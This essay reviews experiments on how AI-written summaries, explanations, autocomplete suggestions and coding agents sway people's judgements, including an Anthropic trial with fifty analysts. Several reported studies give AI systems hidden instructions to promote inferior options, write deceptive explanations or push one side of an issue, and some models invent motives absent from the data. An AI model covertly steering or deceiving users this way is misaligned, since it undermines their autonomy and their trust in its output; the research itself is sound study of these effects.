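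That extra reliance can help or harm, depending on how accurate the software is. When there are only two options, rejecting wrong advice means choosing the right answer. If the software is right 90% of the time, the manager is right in 81% of cases and the colleague in 90%. If it is right only half the time, the manager is right in 67% of cases and the colleague in 57%. So a finding that people "over-rely" on one model may not apply to a model with different accuracy.

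None of this helps measure a lean toward one of two defensible options, because neither option counts as a mistake. The trial with analysts therefore used a flip rate.

### A test for replacement

To find out whether a model has replaced someone's judgement, a researcher has to vary the facts of the case and the model's output separately. Suppose managers see strong and weak job candidates' records, each with a favourable or an unfavourable summary from the model. The invented figures are the shares of candidates the managers would interview.

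| | Strong record, favourable summary | Strong record, unfavourable summary | Weak record, favourable summary | Weak record, unfavourable summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement shifted | 90% | 60% | 40% | 10% |
| Judgement replaced | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

In the top row, the summary makes a difference of 30 points and the record a difference of 50. In the bottom row, the summary makes a difference of 90 points and the record makes none.

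This contrast is hard to see in ordinary use because strong candidates usually get favourable summaries. A manager who reads only the summaries will still interview mostly strong candidates, and will seem to be responding to their records. To tell whether the records affect the manager's decisions, a researcher has to pair some of them with summaries that don't match. An employer could hardly do this with real applicants, which is one reason most of the evidence comes from experiments.

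The other half of the test is to plant errors, such as the false degree in the record or a summary that says fourteen years with an employer instead of four. If managers keep following the summary, it has probably replaced their judgement, provided they had the information to find the error. Managers who have only the summary have to rely on it, however careful they are.

The size of the error matters too. Many people who would miss a wrong date would notice that a candidate had apparently started work at age six. A single planted error is therefore a rather crude test. It would be better to plant errors of several sizes and record how many people still follow the text at each size.

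Researchers can also watch people work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) had 20 professionals think aloud while using the same AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives job applicants. Participants who delegated more got through more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Those with more expertise more often divided up the task and checked the agent's output, and they finished less of the test. Thinking aloud can reveal whether someone checked the output, which can't be determined from the final answer alone. But it may also make people more careful than they would be when working alone, and the sample was small.

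### The "cognitive surrender" experiments

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, make the boldest claim that replacement is common. They define *cognitive surrender* as adopting a model's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition and reasoning. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as when using a calculator.

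Their participants solved seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. Participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much or as little as they liked. On each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

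In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot. Those working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, even though they opened it on only about half of the puzzles. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and people who happened to receive more wrong answers were not reliably less confident.

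The second experiment limited some of its 485 participants to 30 seconds per puzzle. Accuracy fell, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the time limit changed how selectively people followed the chatbot. In the third experiment, with 450 participants, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and were told immediately whether each answer was right. The table shows how often people followed the chatbot once they had opened it. The values in the last two columns were calculated by applying the signal detection formulas to these group percentages, so they only approximate the values for individuals.

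| | Followed correct answers | Followed wrong answers | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.6 | −1.1 |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.2 | −0.8 |

Payment and feedback seem to have worked mainly by helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. They made people only a little less ready to follow the chatbot in general.

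Across all the experiments, Shaw and Nave looked at the puzzles where people opened the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer. They counted 73.2% of these as surrender, because the person gave the chatbot's answer, and 19.7% as offloading, because the person rejected it and answered correctly. In the remaining 7.1%, the person rejected it but was still wrong.

Random assignment makes it hard to dispute that wrong answers from the chatbot made people wrong more often. The term "surrender" is less certain to apply, because Shaw and Nave inferred it from the final answer and didn't observe how anyone reached it. Someone who worked through the puzzle, fell for the tempting wrong answer and then found that the chatbot agreed would still count as having surrendered.

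There may be many such people, because the puzzles are designed to provoke the same wrong answer that the chatbot gave. People working alone were wrong 54% of the time. If those who opened the chatbot would have done equally well without it, about 54 in 100 of them would have been wrong anyway, and the chatbot's mistakes changed the outcome for about 26 in 100, not 80. That assumption is doubtful, since people who ask for help may be the ones who are stuck, in which case the chatbot changed even fewer right answers into wrong ones. The test would be cleaner if the chatbot gave a wrong answer that nobody would think of unaided.

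Following the chatbot was also fairly sensible. Participants had no reason to suspect it was rigged to fail half the time, and in everyday use it would have outperformed most of them. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be best. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw describes the experiments as a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a full account of how people use AI.

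The results are mixed on the test for replacement. People rejected wrong answers more often than correct ones (20% against 7% in the first experiment), and they rejected twice as many wrong answers when they received payment and feedback, so their decisions still depended on the quality of the output. The chatbot probably replaced the judgement of some participants on some puzzles, but these experiments can't show how many.

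### What to compare a narrative with

Shaw and Nave compared results with and without a chatbot, which measures the effect of everything the chatbot supplied. Isolating the effect of a narrative requires other comparisons. Suppose five groups of managers see the same record, and four of the groups also see something else. The average scores in this example are invented.

| What managers see besides the record | Average score | Gap to the model's summary | What the gap measures |
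|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0 | 2.0 | The whole influence of the summary |
| The summary's facts as a list | 5.6 | 1.4 | Links, motives and wording |
| The recommendation "Interview" | 5.9 | 1.1 | Whatever the text adds to a bare verdict |
| A summary written by a person | 6.8 | 0.2 | Whatever is peculiar to the model's text |
| The model's summary | 7.0 | – | – |

A researcher who had only the top and bottom rows might attribute the full two points to the storytelling, when 0.6 points came from drawing attention to certain facts. The comparison with a human writer is the hardest to get right. The two summaries should contain the same facts, lean the same way and be about the same length, and managers should believe the same thing about who wrote them. Otherwise the gap could come from a difference in any of these.

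In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people tables of facts about students or workers and asked whether each student would pass a course, or each worker earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o. The control group got no explanation, while the others read one in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

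People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone, but they were no more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions. In signal detection terms, the explanations seem to have made people more inclined to follow the model and perhaps slightly worse at spotting its errors. Extremely persuasive explanations did not get people to follow the prediction more often than neutral ones did, possibly because they sounded like advertising. Everyone in the experiment was given predictions, so it measured the added effect of the explanations, not the model's total influence.

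A study of misleading advice needs another kind of control. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 participants rated four options before and after talking to an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. The control group talked to a neutral AI adviser, so any difference between the groups came from the hidden instruction rather than from talking to an AI. The hidden instruction multiplied the odds that people preferred an inferior option by roughly 5 to 8. Most participants still called these advisers helpful, which suggests that asking people whether they found a text useful is a poor way to detect its influence.

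### When measuring changes the result

Asking for ratings both before and after a text has a drawback, because someone who has already written down a 5 has an opinion to defend. Yaniv and colleagues (2012) argue that people with a prior opinion revise their estimates by a different process, in which that opinion biases how much weight they give advice. In *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel suggest that people would use others' opinions better if they suspended their own judgement. They compared people who could estimate a food's calories themselves before seeing other people's estimates with people who could not.

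If a prior opinion has this effect, an experiment that asks for a score first will tend to underestimate how much a summary influences a manager who starts with the summary. Comparing separate groups avoids the problem because each person gives only one score, but researchers then can't calculate individual weights, and the mixture problem returns. They can partly address this by asking a random half of the readers for a first score. If that half's final scores match the other half's on average, asking for a first score probably didn't distort the results much.

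Participants who rate a candidate, read a paragraph by an AI and then rate the same candidate again can also easily guess what the study is about. Some will change their rating to oblige the researchers, and others will refuse to change it to look independent. A neutral adviser is a useful control here too, because participants in both groups can make the same guess. Hiding the AI's lean, as in the trial with analysts, also helps.

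Records of real use avoid these problems because the users aren't taking part in an experiment. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* describes an automated analysis of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The analysis looked for signs that a conversation might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe type, a potential distortion of the user's view of reality, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Mild cases of each type appeared in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70.

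Those figures give an idea of how often risky conversations happen, but they don't measure influence. *How often do AI chatbots lead users down a harmful path?* reports that the researchers said they had measured the potential for disempowerment, not confirmed harm, and that randomised trials would be a better guide. A log doesn't include the counterfactual, which is what the same user would have concluded without the model. If a manager pastes the software's summary into an interview invitation, the log shows that the two texts match, but not whether the manager took the view from the summary or already held it and asked for a paragraph to support it.

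## Summaries and explanations written by a model

A model that writes a summary can raise or lower the hiring manager's score by choosing which facts to keep, which to put first and what tone to use, or by adding something that isn't in the record. The text it writes to explain a prediction can influence a reader in the same ways.

### What changes between a text and its summary

An Amazon customer called a Samsung tablet fun and useful for the price. The customer liked the apps, found the tablet light, attractive and sometimes very fast, and still enjoyed it most of the time. But the customer was returning it because of poor storage, battery life and speakers. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, summarized the review in four sentences. Half of the first sentence is praise, and everything after it is about faults and the return. The summary contains no invented details, but it leaves out the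 price, the speed, the weight and the remark about enjoying the tablet.

The example comes from Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, an early version of the paper they later published as *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*. They count it as a change from neutral to negative, but it may not be much of a distortion, since a customer who returns a product is presumably unhappy with it.

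Researchers had language models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers counted a change of framing when a summary's label differed from its source's. In the published version of the study, which covers six models, the framing changed in 26.4% of cases on average.

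Some of that is probably measurement error. When Alessa and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini on 500 reviews, its labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If its errors on a review and on the summary were independent, its labels would show a change for about 15% of perfectly faithful summaries (1 − 0.92² ≈ 0.15). The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a faithful summary of a confusing review will often be confusing in the same way. But three of the models had rates of only 14.5% to 16% on the Amazon reviews, so it's hard to know how often they really changed the framing. Two models added later had higher rates, 27% to 28% on reviews and 42% to 46% on interviews. All six models are small or old by current standards.

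Perhaps surprisingly, the four models in the early version toned down praise in reviews more often than they exaggerated it. The most common change in their summaries was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 6% to 7% of summaries by three of the models and 21% of summaries by the fourth. About 4% of summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one.

*How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism* (Kaeberlein and Alikhani, 2025) found that AI's measured tone could make misinformation more convincing and reduce the presence of relevant voices, most visibly in writing about human rights.

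To study the effect of order, Alessa and colleagues divided each source into thirds and measured how close in meaning the summary was to each third. In 10.1% of cases, the summary was clearly closer to the opening than to the middle. They treat this as a bias because they think every part of a review or interview should count. The paper's peer-review editor disagreed about interviews, and argued that there would be no point in summarising them if all parts were equally valid. People also tend to put their main point near the beginning, and when they do, a good summary should resemble the opening.

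A reviewer objected more broadly that the study has no human summaries to compare with, so nobody can tell whether the models are worse than people. Alessa and colleagues conceded this, but replied that companies use models at a scale where human summarisers aren't feasible, so what matters is whether the models' biases are acceptable. That answer is reasonable for a shopping site with millions of reviews, but less convincing for a hiring manager, who could ask a colleague to write the summary or just read the record.

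The paper's 60.3% "hallucination" rate comes from a test in which models judged whether political news stories from after their training were true. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* wrongly presents it as how often the models hallucinated when asked about products. In the early version's results, three small models wrongly rejected 25%, 65% and 91% of the true stories, and the 60.3% appears to be the average of these rates. It shows that the models were bad at judging news they had never seen, not how often a summary contains an invented detail, such as the motive in the hiring example.

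Alessa and colleagues also tried 18 ways to reduce these problems and found that fixing one often made another worse. Telling one model to be an unbiased summariser reduced its framing changes on interviews only slightly, from 21.9% to 21.0%. Making it summarise each third of a review separately improved its coverage of the whole text, but more than doubled the share of summaries that favoured the opening over the middle, from 7.0% to 15.1%.

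### The 32% figure

The same team tested whether a changed framing affects what people do. Seventy people read either original product reviews or model-written summaries and said whether they would buy the product. According to the paper's abstract, people were 32% more likely to buy after reading a summary.

That figure is in percentage points. Readers of the summaries said they would buy in 84% of cases and readers of the reviews in 52%, according to *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, a statement from the team's university, UC San Diego. Live Science gives the shares as 83.7% and 52.3%, a difference of 31.4 points. In relative terms, readers of the summaries were 60% more likely to say they would buy (83.7 ÷ 52.3 = 1.60).

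So "32% more likely" understates the relative effect in the experiment, but it greatly overstates the effect of an ordinary summary, because the experiment used only summaries that had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. If such summaries make up 4% of all summaries, as in the early version, and the rest have no effect, the average rise in purchases is about 0.04 × 31, or 1.2 percentage points. The more common change from positive to neutral would presumably reduce purchases, so the overall effect could be negative.

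The price people said they would pay rose by just 4.5%, so a small shift in judgement may have changed many decisions. About half the readers of the original reviews would have bought the product. Many of the others may have been close to buying it, and a slightly more favourable view could have been enough to change their decision.

The experiment also lacks a group that read accurate summaries. A summary is shorter and tidier than a rambling review, which might make a product more appealing even when the framing is accurate. The changed framing therefore may not account for all 31 points.

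### Explaining a prediction

Models also write justifications for conclusions that the reader can already see. A bank's software may reject a loan application and give only a score. SHAP, a widely used technique, calculates how much each fact about the applicant raised or lowered that score, but the result can be a chart with dozens of numbers. A language model can put these numbers into words. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) distinguishes descriptions, which restate the numbers, from narratives, which link the facts to the decision by cause and effect.

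In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write such narratives. They gave it the SHAP numbers and asked for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences about why the software could have made its prediction. Over 90% of the lay readers they surveyed found the stories convincing. In a test about credit decisions, people answered more questions about the software's reasoning correctly with a story than with a SHAP chart. However, Marusich and colleagues note in their review of this work that the stories didn't affect whether people's own decisions agreed with the software's.

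The gain in understanding is useful, particularly for an applicant who wants to know what to change. The stories also convinced readers, but this is weaker evidence that they were good, because the model was told to make them plausible. Suppose SHAP shows that a short time in the current job lowered an applicant's score. The story might add that people who frequently change jobs have unstable incomes. This sounds right, but the SHAP numbers contain nothing about income stability. *How good is my story?* (2024) puts such additions in a separate category, "assumptions", because nobody can check them against the explanation the story is based on.

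### Does an explanation improve the decision?

Marusich and colleagues tested whether explanations help people judge students' results and workers' incomes. Eight groups of 40 people saw GPT-4o's predictions, either alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. After six practice judgements, each participant made 20 more, rating their confidence each time and then finding out whether they were right.

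One of the workers was a 28-year-old executive with a degree and large investment gains who worked 28 hours a week. GPT-4o predicted a high income, although the short hours seemed to point the other way. The neutral explanation noted that executive pay often includes bonuses and stock options. The mildly persuasive one suggested that the hours could imply a high hourly wage. The prompt for the extremely persuasive version asked for "a propaganda and logical fallacies style", and that version described the short week as a strategic choice to balance work and life. The data contained only the number of hours, and all three versions added a reason, much as the hiring summary added a motive.

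The neutral explanation was therefore neutral only in tone. It still gave reasons to accept the prediction and to discount the evidence against it. This might be why making the text more persuasive added so little.

Marusich and colleagues found that only neutral explanations reliably made people follow the model more. The increase with mildly persuasive explanations fell just short of statistical reliability, and with extremely persuasive ones reliance seemed to fall back. Accuracy stayed about the same throughout. The researchers had expected persuasive explanations to make people follow the model more and get fewer answers right.

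People followed GPT-4o more often without becoming more accurate, even though it was right about 70% of the time. This can happen when too much of the extra reliance falls on wrong predictions. Suppose an explanation makes people 3 percentage points more likely to follow a right prediction and 7 points more likely to follow a wrong one. With two options, the gain is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points and the loss is 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 points, so accuracy stays the same.

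The figures in that example are invented, but Marusich and colleagues saw a similar pattern. People who saw only the prediction were noticeably less likely to follow it when it was wrong. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some groups more. This analysis was exploratory, meaning they had not committed to it in advance, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it heavily.

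The same caution applies to two other results. About 30% of participants were more accurate than the model when they saw a bare prediction or a neutral explanation, compared with 23% or 24% with the persuasive versions. This difference could be due to chance. People also took much longer to answer after the extremely persuasive text, even though the timer didn't start until the whole explanation was on the screen. They may have been rereading it or arguing with it, but the experiment can't show which.

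Participants learned the right answer after every judgement, which rarely happens at work. A recruiter, for example, may never find out how a rejected candidate would have done. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, payment and immediate feedback together made people much better at rejecting wrong answers, so wrong explanations might do more harm at work than they did in this study. The model that wrote the explanations is also now old. Marusich and colleagues generated new ones with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found similar differences in tone between the styles, but did not test the new texts on people.

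The three styles of explanation were of similar length, so length can't explain the differences between them, but it could partly explain the difference between an explanation and a bare prediction. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), by Steyvers and colleagues, reports that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between people's confidence in an answer and the model's own confidence the *calibration gap*. If a model gives its answer a 60% chance of being right and the reader is 80% sure of it, the gap is 20 percentage points.

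They narrowed the gap by rewording the explanations to match how confident the model was. People also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, while none of the explanations in Marusich and colleagues' experiment seems to have had that effect. This suggests that a hiring summary may help the manager more if it says "the record gives no reason for either departure" than if it supplies a reason in a fluent paragraph.

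### Explanations for false claims

Every explanation in Marusich and colleagues' experiment was a good-faith defence of the model's prediction. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, studied explanations meant to mislead. Their 1,192 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system called the statement true or false, and participants could revise their rating. About half of this feedback was deceptive. Some participants got only the verdict, while others also got a reason written by the early language model GPT-3.

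Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than wrong verdicts alone did. They also changed people's ratings more than honest explanations did. The rating scale may account for part of this second result, because a person who already rates a true headline 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation but down three after a deceptive one. The comparison with wrong verdicts alone doesn't have this problem, so it's better evidence that the explanations themselves misled people.

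High scores on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers did not reliably protect people, and neither did lower trust in AI. Whether the explanation supported the verdict mattered more. One explanation backed a headline about a news channel's plans to expand by saying that the channel supported Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Both claims could be true without showing that the channel planned to expand. Participants found logically invalid explanations like this less credible, so Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to spot invalid arguments. That wouldn't help with a valid argument from a false premise. The invented motive in the hiring summary is closer to this second kind, because the favourable reading follows if the candidate really did leave in search of wider responsibility.

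The researchers checked the explanations and kept the best ones, so the results may not hold for typical deceptive explanations. At least one trivia item also seems to be mislabelled. The paper lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and its deceptive explanation says that the box is bright orange so that people can find it after a crash. Flight recorders are orange, so anyone persuaded by that explanation reached the correct answer. This makes the results for headlines more trustworthy than those for trivia.

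### Advice that reduces some biases and increases others

The manager in the hiring example could also misjudge the record without a model. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, describes an experiment on whether a model can correct people's own biases. In August 2025, BIT gave a series of problems to 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. One group had no AI. A second could choose to consult an assistant built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A third had to send the assistant at least one message before answering, though BIT describes this group as seeing advice by default. A fourth also had to use the assistant, but BIT had instructed that assistant to ask questions that prompt reflection instead of giving answers.

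Three of the problems worked as follows:

- *Sunk cost* is money already spent that nobody can recover. Participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting, with either £300 or £30 already paid, and then learned of a better room that was free. The money spent should make no difference.
- *Outcome bias* means judging a decision by its result. Participants imagined driving a passenger to the airport by the route that is late 11% of the time instead of 15%. They then heard that the passenger had caught or missed the flight, and chose a route for next time.
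- A *decoy* is an option that exists to make another look good. Participants chose between an online magazine subscription for £43 and a print and online bundle for £92. Half of them also saw a print-only subscription for £92, which is plainly worse than the bundle.

The table shows by how many percentage points the irrelevant detail changed people's choices, calculated from BIT's regression results. For the decoy, the figure is the fall in the share of people who chose the cheap subscription.

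| | No AI | AI optional | AI required | AI prompting reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome bias | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Decoy | 10 | 18 | 30 | 17 |

Required advice roughly halved the sunk cost effect and cut outcome bias by two-thirds. The smaller reductions in the other two AI groups could be due to chance. But required advice also tripled the decoy effect.

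BIT's own trials of the assistant suggest why. Without the decoy, the assistant warned that the expensive bundle might be a pricing trick, which favoured the cheap subscription. With the decoy, it correctly identified the trick but still recommended the bundle as the most logical choice. The decoy, an option nobody should want, had changed the advice, and many people seem to have followed that advice. A manager could have the same problem if the software's summary of one candidate depends on which other candidates were in the comparison.

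A fourth problem tested anchoring. BIT asked whether the number of babies born each day in the United States was above or below a random number, either 100 or 50,000, and then asked for an estimate. The higher number raised the median estimate by about 24,000 without AI, but by only 2,000 when AI advice was required. However, the true figure is about 9,900, and the assistant could supply something close to it, so people who copied a good estimate would show almost no anchoring even if they were no better at ignoring a random number.

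The reflective assistant did best on a pair of moral dilemmas in which one person must die to save five. Most people accept switching a train onto a side track where it will kill one person, but not pushing someone off a bridge to stop it. People who talked to the reflective assistant treated the two cases more alike, possibly because its questions drew attention to what the cases have in common. Many philosophers think pushing someone is worse, so whether this is an improvement depends on one's ethics.

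Unequal dropout makes all of these comparisons less certain. The completion rate was 94% without AI, 83% with optional AI, 70% with required AI and 65% with the reflective assistant. More people probably dropped out of the AI groups because waiting for replies took longer. Those who stayed may have been more patient or more willing to take advice. BIT calculated that some of the effects could shrink a lot or even reverse if the dropouts' answers had been as unfavourable to its results as possible.

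BIT then took the assistant away and gave everyone two new problems, one with a decoy gym membership and one about a cinema ticket that some had already paid for. The groups that had used AI were no less prone to either bias than the group that hadn't. Required advice had made people less likely to stick with the hotel because of the £300, but it didn't make them more willing to skip a bad film.

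## Suggestions adopted while writing or analysing data

A manager who reads the software's summary knows they didn't write it, but it is harder to keep track of which words are the model's when it suggests text during the manager's own work. Suppose the manager is writing to a colleague about the candidate and has typed "They left both jobs". The software suggests "in search of wider responsibility", and the manager presses tab to accept it. The invented motive is now part of the manager's message, and the next sentence has to follow on from it.

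The manager can then come to hold the suggestion as their own position for several reasons. They may find its explanation of the departures convincing. Writing it down may persuade them further, since Hamby, Krause-Galoni and colleagues found that people who tell a story shift their own views towards it. Accepting the suggestion is also less work than thinking of another ending. And if the colleague later asks about the two departures, the manager will have an answer ready but may have forgotten where it came from.

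### Writing with a biased assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) were the first to show that a writing assistant's suggestions can shift people's opinions on a public issue, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others used an assistant built on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. For some participants, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for others that it is bad. Participants' posts shifted towards the assistant's view, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

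Jakesch and colleagues call it *latent persuasion* when a tool makes some opinions easier to express than others and its users' views shift, even if nobody set out to persuade them.

When a participant argued strongly against the view the assistant was meant to promote, GPT-3 tended to continue the participant's argument instead. The researchers wanted to find out what a strongly biased assistant could do, so they kept it biased by inserting a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. An ordinary assistant would probably be more likely to follow the writer's opinion when that opinion is clear.

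*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) describes two further experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Participants again wrote about public issues while an assistant suggested text that favoured one side. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists the death penalty, standardised tests in education and voting rights for felons among the issues.

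Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that attitudes moved towards the assistant's side by roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, or about an eighth of the scale's range. The mixture problem applies here too. Everyone may have moved half a point, or one person in eight may have gone from one extreme to the other, though the second seems unlikely on a subject like the death penalty.

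Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions influenced people of all political leanings and had a stronger effect than ready-made arguments that people only read. The researchers attribute this to users in effect writing the biased view themselves, which can change what they believe. This can't fully explain the effect, because Particle.news reports a shift even when people did not accept the suggested text. Those people may have put the assistant's arguments into their own words, or they may have had to think about each suggestion to reject it, which someone skimming a finished text doesn't have to do.

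Most participants found the suggestions reasonable and noticed neither the bias nor any change in their own views. This is perhaps unsurprising, since participants with the biased assistant had no opposing suggestions for comparison, and people who have moved towards a view tend to find the arguments for it reasonable.

The researchers also warned some people before they wrote, and others afterwards, that the assistant was biased, but Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". One possible reason is that people who are warned still don't know what they would have thought without the suggestions, so they can't tell how much to correct. Scientific American also describes a warning about misinformation. A one-sided suggestion can be entirely true, so people who looked only for false statements may have found none and felt reassured.

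### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

People in an online experiment lose nothing by changing their opinions, and few have a professional duty to get them right. The analyst trial used earlier as the example of a flip rate tested people on their own kind of work. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the assumption behind the trial, that an expert who hands work to an AI agent still makes the decisions that matter. The agent was Anthropic's own Claude Code, which writes and runs code on request.

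Herdağdelen and colleagues asked 50 analysts to advise a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidises an advisory service for its members, and about 40% of them have enrolled. Its board wants to know whether to offer the service to every farm or discontinue it. The service has to raise productivity by about 3% to 4% to be worthwhile, but the board hasn't defined productivity.

All the analysts had passed a test on causal inference, the methods for working out what a programme caused when nobody assigned people to it at random. Each had to make four choices on which competent analysts could disagree. The table lists the choices and how often the analysts followed the agent. The percentages come from a Chinese news report on the trial, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

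| Choice | First option | Second option | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight farms | All farms equally | Larger producers count for more | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Change over time | Direct comparison with adjustments | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms | All members | 81% |

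In the third choice, for example, neither option is a mistake, because each rests on an assumption that nobody can fully check. The analyst can compare how much enrolled and other farms changed after the service began, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes any lasting difference between the two groups, but it assumes that they would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Or the analyst can compare the two groups directly and adjust for differences such as size and soil, which assumes that the data include every difference that matters.

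For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. A fifth flip did the same for the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to treat the option as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached that point, and make the best case the data allowed. The instructions also forbade lying, inventing data or hiding unfavourable results, and allowed the agent to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

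The four percentages average 86%, the figure the researchers report, compared with the 50% they would expect if the agent had no influence. Analysts did not follow the agent on about 28 of the 200 choices. The flip rate was 72 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 83, so the influence was large even at the low end.

In 38 cases, an analyst stated a preference before the agent did. When the agent then argued for the other option, the analyst switched 60% of the time, compared with 6% when the agent agreed. 新智元 reports that one analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading background material and wrote a detailed plan before turning to the agent. The agent wrote the code and recommended the opposite of the plan on two choices, and the analyst accepted its recommendation in a single line.

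### What the agent prefers without instructions

The researchers told Claude Code to argue for these options, so the trial doesn't show how strongly an agent would argue without that instruction. An ordinary agent may mention its choice in passing, or build it into the code without mentioning it. Either could influence an analyst less than an argument would, or could have more influence because the analyst can't object to a choice that goes unnoticed.

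An agent without such instructions still has preferences. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that when the researchers ran the agent with no assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If the five choices were independent and equally consistent, the agent chose the same option about 98% of the time for each (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90).

This makes the coin flips a milder test than ordinary use in one respect, because they split the analysts about evenly and a reader who compared several reports would have seen the disagreement. If every analyst uses the same agent without a coin flip, nearly all of them will hear the case for the same options. A second analyst's report would then add little to the first, although the board might take their agreement as confirmation.

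Telling a coding agent what one believes may not change its analysis much. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes a test on a question that divides social scientists, whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Human researchers' beliefs about immigration affected how they set up the analysis, and so what they found. When the prompt gave two coding agents an anti-immigration belief, their average estimate barely changed, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. The agents did alter some of their decisions, but in different directions from researchers who held that belief. It is reassuring that the agents didn't bend the result to please a user, but it also means that a user who only states an opinion may still get the agent's usual analysis.

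### How four choices settle a recommendation

The fifth coin flip had a weaker apparent effect. When the agent favoured offering the service to everyone, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing the service. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the difference at 17 percentage points, with p = 0.069. If the agent's lean had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5%. With about 25 analysts on each side, the difference amounts to four or five people, so the trial can't establish an effect or rule out a fairly large one.

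We would expect less influence at this stage because, by the time the analysts reached the recommendation, they had an estimate and the board had given them a threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that yield per hectare rose by 6% on enrolled farms, but yield per unit of cost rose by only 2% because those farms also spent more. An analyst who chose the first measure would recommend offering the service to everyone, and one who chose the second would recommend discontinuing it. Both would have applied the board's rule correctly, and the agent would not have needed to argue for either recommendation.

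In the trial, each of the four choices could move the estimate by several percentage points, so the researchers checked how well the four leans alone predicted an analyst's recommendation. Among analysts who recommended either offering the service to everyone or discontinuing it, the leans predicted the right one 82% of the time. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Coin flips unrelated to farming set the leans, yet predicting from them cut the error rate by more than half, from 39% to 18%.

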